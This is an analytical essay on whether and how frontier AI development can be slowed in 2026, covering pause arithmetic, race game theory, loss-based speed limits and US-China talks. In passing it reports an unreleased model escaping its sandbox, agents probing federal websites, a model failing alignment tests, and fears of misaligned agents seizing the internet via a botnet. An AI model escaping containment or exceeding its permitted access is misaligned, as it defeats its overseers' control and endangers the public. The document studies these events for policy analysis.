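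Better methods make any limit on chips less effective. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, who thinks that more efficient use of computing accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration. If the same number of chips produces more capability every year, governments have to keep lowering the cap just to hold capability constant.

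Open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, also weaken control. The best of them are Chinese. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on its own capability index. Once an open model catches up, the safeguards on a closed model no longer keep its capabilities from people who want to misuse them, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

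But this applies more to using existing models than to creating stronger ones, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone the chips to train its successor. The usual comparison also leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own data show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. The lag behind the most capable models is therefore longer than the lag behind those the public can use.

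### How much delay a pause buys

The rival's lag also limits how much one developer can delay a capability by pausing alone. Suppose the leader would reach the capability at time T and its nearest rival g months later. If the leader pauses for p months and the rival continues at the same speed, the leader arrives at T + p and the rival at T + g. The capability appears at the earlier of these times, so the delay is min(p, g), the shorter of the pause and the rival's lag.

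If a leading company pauses for a year while its closest rival is three months behind, the pause delays the frontier by only three months. The argument "if we stop, someone else will do it" relies on this arithmetic, which is correct given its assumptions. By the same arithmetic, a pause still causes some delay unless a rival is level with the company that pauses or ahead of it.

A pause can delay AI development for longer if rivals join it. The delay is limited by the gap between the leader and the closest developer that is still working. If three American companies are within two months of each other and the best developer outside the group is nine months behind them, a pause by one company delays development by at most two months, and a joint pause by up to nine. Most of the added delay comes when the last of the three joins, because until then a close rival is still working.

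The delay changes again if the rival has been copying the leader. A follower can learn from a leader's published research, hire its staff, or train on the outputs of its models. Suppose that once the follower catches up with the paused leader, it has nothing left to copy and moves at a fraction s of its former speed. For a pause longer than g, the delay at the end of the pause is p − s(p − g). This is again g if s is 1, and the full length of the pause, p, if s is 0 because the follower can only imitate.

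| Hypothetical case | Pause (months) | Lag of nearest developer still working (months) | Delay at end of pause (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause by the leader | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Long pause by the leader | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Close rivals join the leader | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Rival slows to half speed with nothing to copy | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Leader pauses while a rival is level | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has published a good estimate of s, but developers act as though copying matters. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, a leader that kept its methods secret while it paused would get more delay from the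 pause, but would leave the public with less to deliberate about.

The delay may not last. A developer that has paused training can keep buying chips and improving its methods, and move faster when it resumes. If it paused for six months and returned at one and a half times its old speed, it would make up the lost six months in a year. So the sum is best read as an estimate of the delay at the end of a pause, and people would have to use the extra time before the developer caught up.

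Grace warns against treating a finite delay as if it were nothing, which she suspects is common among people who think about AI risk. Three months is long enough to finish a safety test or hold a citizens' assembly, but much too short to negotiate a treaty.

### What developers did after calling for a slowdown

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

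In an essay of September 12, Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to slow down as a matter of policy. Amodei argued that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers now had plenty to study and little time to do it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

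Under the plan, each developer would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Developers in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Getting the US and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

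Anthropic's unconditional promise was therefore about inspection. Evaluators might find a reason to delay a model, but their presence alone doesn't slow development. The limits on speed depended on other companies and governments.

The other companies responded warmly within days. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), Altman pledged to bring in evaluators too, Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these replies included a date or a limit. The Business Times also doubted that antitrust enforcers would let competitors coordinate their pace and questioned how investors would react. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and a company acting alone needs neither.

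President Trump was not persuaded, and told reporters later that month that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the remark alongside the clearest case of a developer stopping. On September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

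The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which dates the restart to October 1. That would mean some work had stopped before the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported OpenAI's confirmation in late October that it had resumed training and using its most advanced models internally, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training. By the delay calculation, the pause could have held back the frontier by at most 11 days, or less if a rival was fewer than 11 days behind. But it did change how OpenAI trains its models, which was its stated purpose.

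Meanwhile, the company kept releasing models it had already trained. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new model in the "critical" category for cybersecurity risk four days after the announcement. A company can consistently pause training and release a finished model, but someone who heard only the word "pause" would probably have expected both to stop.

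On September 28 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is good evidence that a developer can decline to release a model it has already paid to develop, despite close competition. It is weaker evidence that development slowed, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

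Anthropic's record is similar. It delayed a training run by at least six weeks and released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. If Anthropic led every other developer by more than six weeks, the whole delay slowed the frontier, but if OpenAI was level with it, the frontier may not have slowed at all. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and even the full six weeks is only about an eighth of a year.

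OpenAI stopped or delayed particular pieces of work in response to specific failures, and Anthropic did so mainly to improve one model's alignment and security. A careful company might make these decisions without any theory of pacing. Nobody has yet kept to a limit on development speed that they announced beforehand.

### From promises to a number

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes basing such a limit on how well a model predicts text. Frontier models first learn, in pretraining, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Researchers score the result by the model's loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22 and suggested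 that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits, and none would cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone.

Altman and Brockman gave the idea its political purpose in their November 30 post, where OpenAI presents human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that a limit should be based on loss. Loss covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Lorica (2026), summarising Anthropic's objections in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that a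 limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of the company's models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on loss set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

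Still, loss is the best public measure of OpenAI's pace, and it has been falling fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models by release date, each tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until the trend changed, which the analysis places in February 2026. It then fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

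The break in the METR chart came seven months before Amodei's essay, so it isn't evidence of whether the calls for a slowdown failed. If anything, the acceleration helps explain those calls, since Amodei gave faster progress as one of his reasons for writing. A model released in November also reflects training decisions made months earlier. The chart therefore doesn't show that developers called for a slowdown in September and then acted otherwise.

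People also disagree about what the chart means. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the curve should flatten. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape may be an artefact of measurement, thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

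Other measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain the mismatch. So "seven times faster" describes one company's progress on one stage of training, not the speed of AI as a whole.

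Outsiders know less about Anthropic. The company has published its loss curve and its three measures of pace, which also cover how well it oversees its agents and how it divides up its computing power. It says it would expect those numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, which outsiders could check later. Although METR has seen much more, Anthropic's redactions meant it could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them.

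Measuring a slowdown would require data on models that developers began training after September 2026, many of which will not come out until 2027. It would also require measures besides loss, because a company could hold its loss steady and still speed up development through reinforcement learning.

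## Assessing the argument that competition leaves no choice

A developer that could measure a slowdown perfectly might still refuse to slow down, because a rival would carry on. This argument, the race rationale, applies to countries as well as companies. Each competitor might prefer a slower pace and still think it foolish to slow down first. Whether competition leaves them no choice depends on who the rivals are and on how dangerous the race is for the winner.

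### Two different races

Companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, while states compete for security. These two kinds of competition have different remedies, but people who argue that competition leaves no choice often switch between them.

The companies' case is about money. A frontier model costs so much that its developer relies on current sales and investors' confidence to pay for the next one. A developer that slows down alone can lose sales, investors' confidence, and staff who want to work on the best systems, leaving it with less influence over how the industry handles safety. In September, Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

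But a government can also end the commercial race by binding every company in its territory to the same rule, so that none loses to a domestic competitor by obeying. Karpf calls the present arrangement, in which a handful of unrestrained companies compete for market share and investors' cash, a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Commercial pressure is a decent excuse for a company that won't slow down alone, but not for one that opposes a rule slowing all of them. If anything, it's a reason to lobby for such a rule.

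States have no government above them that could impose such a rule. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the case for racing before attacking it. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, and no country could safely leave that to an adversary. If the winner were authoritarian, its rulers might dominate other countries indefinitely, and their own citizens might never be able to remove them. Restraint is also riskier for the United States than for China, because American journalists, courts and employees would probably expose a secret American project sooner than anyone exposed a Chinese one. President Trump has made a version of this argument, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

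The fear of an authoritarian winner is reasonable, but it doesn't justify every rush that people use it to defend. If OpenAI releases a model a month early to beat Anthropic, the United States gains little on China, because Anthropic was about to release something similar. According to ABC News, Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which leaves open whether Chinese pressure could.

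### A game with two players

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they bear the costs of racing and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and most versions of the race rationale depend on something like it.

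These payoffs leave out the danger of the race itself. Suppose that whenever anyone races there is a chance p of an accident, such as losing control of a system, that leaves both sides with −6 in place of their usual payoff. A lone racer can then expect 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p. The expected payoffs for one side are:

| This side's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −6p |
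| Race | 4 − 10p | 1 − 7p |

Once p is above 0.1, racing alone yields less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so restraint is the best reply to restraint. Racing is still the best reply to racing, since 1 − 7p is greater than −6p for any p below 1. A side that holds back while its rival races suffers the accident anyway. The game is now a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to restrain alone.

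If p is the chance of an accident and q is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint has the higher expected payoff when q is greater than (1 − p)/(9p). With a 15% chance of an accident, a side should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than 63% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 44% with a 20% chance of an accident, and to 11% with a 50% chance. So the more dangerous the race is, the less trust an agreement needs. When p is below 0.1, even a side that was certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

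Verification can help in both situations. In the trust dilemma, inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is complying, since neither wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, they have to make cheating worse than complying. Suppose there is no accident risk, inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the other side races too if they do. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. This is less than the payoff of 3 for keeping the agreement once d is above a third, so catching half of all cheats would be enough. But inspectors must catch the cheat while the other side can still catch up. If superintelligence could go from promising to decisive in a few weeks, inspections every six months would be too infrequent.

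Each side also acts on its own estimate of p. Suppose one government puts the chance of an accident at 2% and the other at 30%. The first will race whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will race as well, even if its own estimate is correct. Evidence about accidents can therefore change the outcome as much as evidence about cheating can.

The result that racing is the best reply to racing also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer has its own independent chance p of causing an accident, restraint becomes the better choice when p is above 1/7, about 14%, even against a rival that is already racing. Someone who thinks the race is that dangerous has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on trust. The payoffs are invented, and different ones would move all of these thresholds. But anyone who says that competition leaves no choice is assuming that the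 real payoffs favor racing.

### More competitors and better information

Real developers also choose how careful to be while racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice for any number of competing teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

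A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But the cut also adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams n or their enmity e rises. If μ is at least en, capability matters so much that no team cuts safety.

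Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes disaster much more likely. Giving teams more information about their own or each other's strength also makes it more likely, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Weak teams take risks when they know only their own strength. If every team's strength is known, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. At full enmity, a leader half a point ahead chooses a safety level of a half, and so accepts an even chance of disaster.

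As an exception to the rule about numbers, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. The effect can be small. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Lower enmity, by contrast, always helps. In the five-team case with full information, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

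This model also offers some support for export controls, since a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. That fits Amodei's argument that democracies should keep an advantage over China and use some of it for safety. But the lead in the model is over the closest competitor, which for an American developer is usually another American company.

The finding about information is a problem for pacing. When OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves to agree on limits, they also show each other who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust, but the teams in their model can't make agreements, so the model can't show which effect is larger. Inspectors could partly solve this by reporting only whether a developer has kept to a limit, not how good its models are.

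The model also assumes that there is a single prize and that safety only slows a team down. Amodei would dispute the second assumption, since he says Anthropic has recruited people because of its safety practices.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to states. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments mainly want to survive. They argue that the same assumptions that give states a reason to race also make racing self-defeating.

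If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

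A country that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it built. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved too fast for other countries to catch up, which would also leave researchers the least time to make it safe. If the system worked as intended, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman add that a government in a race would have to build quickly, in secret "and therefore without public input". On their view, a democracy that raced to protect self-government would have to suspend some of it during the race.

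They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and give each state a payoff of 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read the usual way, their table reverses the last two numbers, but their explanation fits only the order given here.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect". But the low threshold comes from payoffs that already treat the race as extremely dangerous, since in the game with accidents it falls to 11% only when the chance of an accident is 50%.

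Another example in the same paper gives a very different result. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which it considers equally bad. The United States will then build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China wasn't building. This example leaves out the risks of war and of a takeover at home, and any benefit from mutual restraint. So the case for needing only a little trust depends heavily on whether leaders believe in those further dangers, and a president who expects to win without war or a takeover will not believe in them.

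People also disagree about whether inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and both spread through the whole economy. Inspections broad enough to reassure anyone would reveal too many secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would be different because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because nothing in the economy would yet depend on it. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing.

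*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, is more pessimistic. Its contributors argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, and suggest new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The disagreement is partly about what to control. A developer could build a general system for ordinary customers and then keep improving it, and satellite photographs wouldn't show when a commercial project had become an attempt at superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI already train their most capable models in data centres that serve a commercial business, so the clean separation that Katzke and Futerman hope for doesn't currently exist.

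### Whether the rivals want the same thing

All of these models assume that competitors are pursuing the same goal, but the evidence that China shares that goal is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, reports that the AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The plan is to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion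 into OpenAI.

But a published plan is weak evidence about what a government might do in secret or decide next year, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build general intelligence. An adviser in Beijing told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is why China has held back, it might join the race as soon as it had the chips. The article also came out before the acceleration that Amodei dates to this summer, which may have changed minds in Beijing as it did in San Francisco. The evidence counts against an all-out Chinese state race for superintelligence as of the spring, but it doesn't show that China has no interest in one.

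American claims about China's intentions deserve the same scepticism. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

The word "race" may also be wrong for AI itself. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, Scott Alexander argues that no country won an electricity race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. The same goes for cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were a real race because a country either had them or didn't. But a country with slightly worse stealth bombers still has bombers, and Alexander thinks AI is more like that, because a country two years behind would still have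 AI, though a worse version.

Alexander allows for one exception, a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes unbeatable. But developers would then have no chance to correct a system's faults before it reached the next level of ability, and they would very probably lose control of it. People therefore can't consistently dismiss concerns about alignment because AI is an ordinary technology and also claim that the race is too important to delay for alignment.

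Alexander's history is a little too comforting. Nobody "won" steam power either, but countries that industrialised early conquered many that hadn't, and British steamships helped to defeat China in the First Opium War. A general technology can shift the balance of power for decades even if nobody wins a race to develop it. Alexander also doubted a fast takeoff partly because computing power was the limit, whereas Amodei now says that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI is the main reason for faster progress. If Amodei is right, Alexander's exception, a fast takeoff, has become more plausible, which strengthens both the case for trying to win and the case for slowing down.

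Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead, and in which abilities, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Anyone who relies on the race rationale should be able to answer these questions, because the answers determine how much a delay would matter. A three-month delay could be decisive in a fast takeoff but trivial in a long contest over who makes best use of AI in manufacturing.

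A race can start even if both sides are mistaken about each other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the language of a race carries its own risks, apart from those of an actual race. The dangers they examined include cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. The trust dilemma shows how talk of a race could start one. If the chance of an accident is 20%, a government holds back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If talk of an inevitable race lowered that estimate from 50% to 40%, the government would race even though its rival had done nothing.

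Transformer, whose author has since worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same subject, gives an example. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai just after the plan came out, a Chinese participant said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes what the model predicts.

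### How China answered, and what the two governments agreed

China's response to Amodei's call for a slower pace shows how a rival may view an offer of restraint. In the essay that made this call, Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. He wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The Chinese state-run newspaper quoted a technology commentator who found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing likened the plan to a Cold War script.

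Four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the American companies really wanted to protect their market dominance. A Beijing analyst told the newspaper that the leaders were trying to turn short-term technical advantages into lasting barriers for other firms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. The newspaper promotes its own side, and praised China's open-weight models in the same article. But some Americans made the same complaint, including the former White House official David Sacks, who called the proposal regulatory capture.

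The Chinese objection exposes a weakness in the two-player game, in which both sides get 3 for mutual restraint. If restraint freezes an American lead, China gets less, say 2. Racing alone still offers China 4 − 10p, so it would prefer restraint only if the chance of an accident were above 20%, twice the earlier threshold. An American negotiator who wants an agreement may have to offer something in return, such as access to the benefits of AI or looser limits on older chips. Amodei could reply that China would have no reason to negotiate if it expected to take the lead. These points could both be true, in which case export controls would help give China a reason to negotiate but also make a deal harder to reach.

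The governments did start talking. When Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on September 24, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two countries then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text refers only to "AI" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

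When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

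None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become. Xi gave up little by making his appeals, since the country that is behind has the most to gain from a rule that slows the leader. Amodei's call for a slower pace likewise came from a company that was ahead. Still, the talks are evidence against the claim that China won't discuss AI safety, and in 2026 it was the American president who publicly rejected global rules. The incident channel could also be more useful than it looks, because two governments that share reports of accidents may come to agree on how dangerous the race is. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's value for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

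### One premise, opposite policies

Even if China really is racing, it isn't clear what the United States should do. Transformer recounts that the Biden administration cited the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and the Trump administration then cited it to justify removing regulation and spreading American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

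Critics of pacing reason in the same way. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that the winner takes all. Katzke and Futerman consider the stakes equally high but conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence. Amodei wants to combine a slower pace with export controls and negotiations.

Since the same premise leads to such different policies, the choice between them must depend mostly on other premises. Someone who wants fewer rules at home has to show that a given rule would slow American developers enough to lose them their lead, and that racing without the rule is safe enough to be worthwhile. A duty to report accidents would slow developers far less than a two-year ban on training, so "China is racing" is not an argument against both. Trump's remark in September that America leads by a lot makes the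 case harder, because developers with a large lead could accept a modest delay and stay ahead. Someone who wants an agreement has to show that both governments could come to see the danger as shared, and that each could detect cheating in time to respond.

The two policies also conflict. Unless a government can make its own companies hold back, it cannot promise a rival that its country will do so. If the United States waits for China's agreement before giving itself that power, it will have nothing to offer when negotiations begin, and China will have good reason to keep racing.

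## Tracing what inevitability claims do in lawmaking

A government usually needs a law to restrain its own companies, and many legislators have heard that nobody can restrain AI development. If they believe it, they have little reason to write such a law. Some critics therefore treat an inevitability claim as a policy choice in itself. A legislator who acts on the claim has decided not to restrain AI development, without having to argue for that decision.

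### How a forecast can turn into a policy

The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Lawmakers accept that advanced AI will arrive whatever they do.
2. They drop the options that would slow or stop it, such as a cap on computing, because these now look futile. They keep the options that help society adapt.
3. With no limit in prospect, investors pay for bigger data centres and developers train bigger models.
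4. More capable systems arrive, and the forecast looks correct.

O'Sullivan, writing in Noema in December 2025, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability", and thinks that executives who say nobody can stop progress really mean "you can't stop us". He also gives a reason the second step is hard to reverse. If the promised breakthroughs don't come, private investors may lose money, but the public will be left with data centres that use a lot of power and an industrial policy built around them. The more a government has invested in AI, the more it will see a limit as wasting that investment.

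It is easy to read too much into the fourth step, because a legislature that never tries to limit AI can't later point to AI's arrival as proof that limits would have failed. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that nobody can stop superintelligence and that governments could stop it if they tried. On either view, superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving by 2032 if governments don't try. If it then arrives and nobody has tried, the citizen has learned nothing about which view was right, because its arrival was equally likely on both. Only an attempt to stop it could provide that evidence. Suppose serious limits would cut the chance to 85% if nobody can stop superintelligence and to 40% if governments can. If it arrived despite the limits, the citizen should become 68% confident that nobody could have stopped it. If it didn't arrive, that confidence should fall to 20%.

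The forecast may still be true. If limits would fail, lawmakers lose little by dropping them and may save a lot of money and effort. But dropping them is still a decision, and a legislator who makes it should have evidence about the specific limits proposed, just as one who votes for them should.

The move from the first step to the second is the weakest part of the argument, since people who expect AI to arrive often want more regulation. In September, Senator Adam Schiff asked whether Congress was asleep at the wheel "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown". Schiff (2026) concluded in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had to legislate, and he has since introduced one of the strictest bills before Congress.

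O'Sullivan's own examples also fit poorly with his claim that belief in inevitability leads governments to leave developers alone. He complains that talk of superintelligence has drawn governments' attention to hypothetical future systems and away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. As evidence, he cites the British government's taskforce on frontier AI and President Biden's 2023 executive order (revoked by Trump in January 2025), which put its heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models. But in both cases, governments expected very powerful AI and responded by scrutinizing its developers more, even if O'Sullivan is right that the attention was misplaced. How lawmakers respond to a belief in inevitability seems to depend on whether they are more afraid of the technology or of losing it to someone else.

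### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

The best place to look for the first two steps is a legislature that is still deciding what to do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Their subjects included journalism, election deepfakes, general rules for AI and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one people testified, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and the recordings total 15 hours.

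Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then grouped passages of one to six lines from the testimony into themes and looked for ideas about AI that the participants shared. She found three that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies building it were serving American values.

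Her clearest example of the second idea comes from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". His reasons were that the algorithms are published and that anyone can easily send software around the world. These reasons apply to existing AI, but much less to the next generation, which needs large numbers of the chips Nvidia sells.

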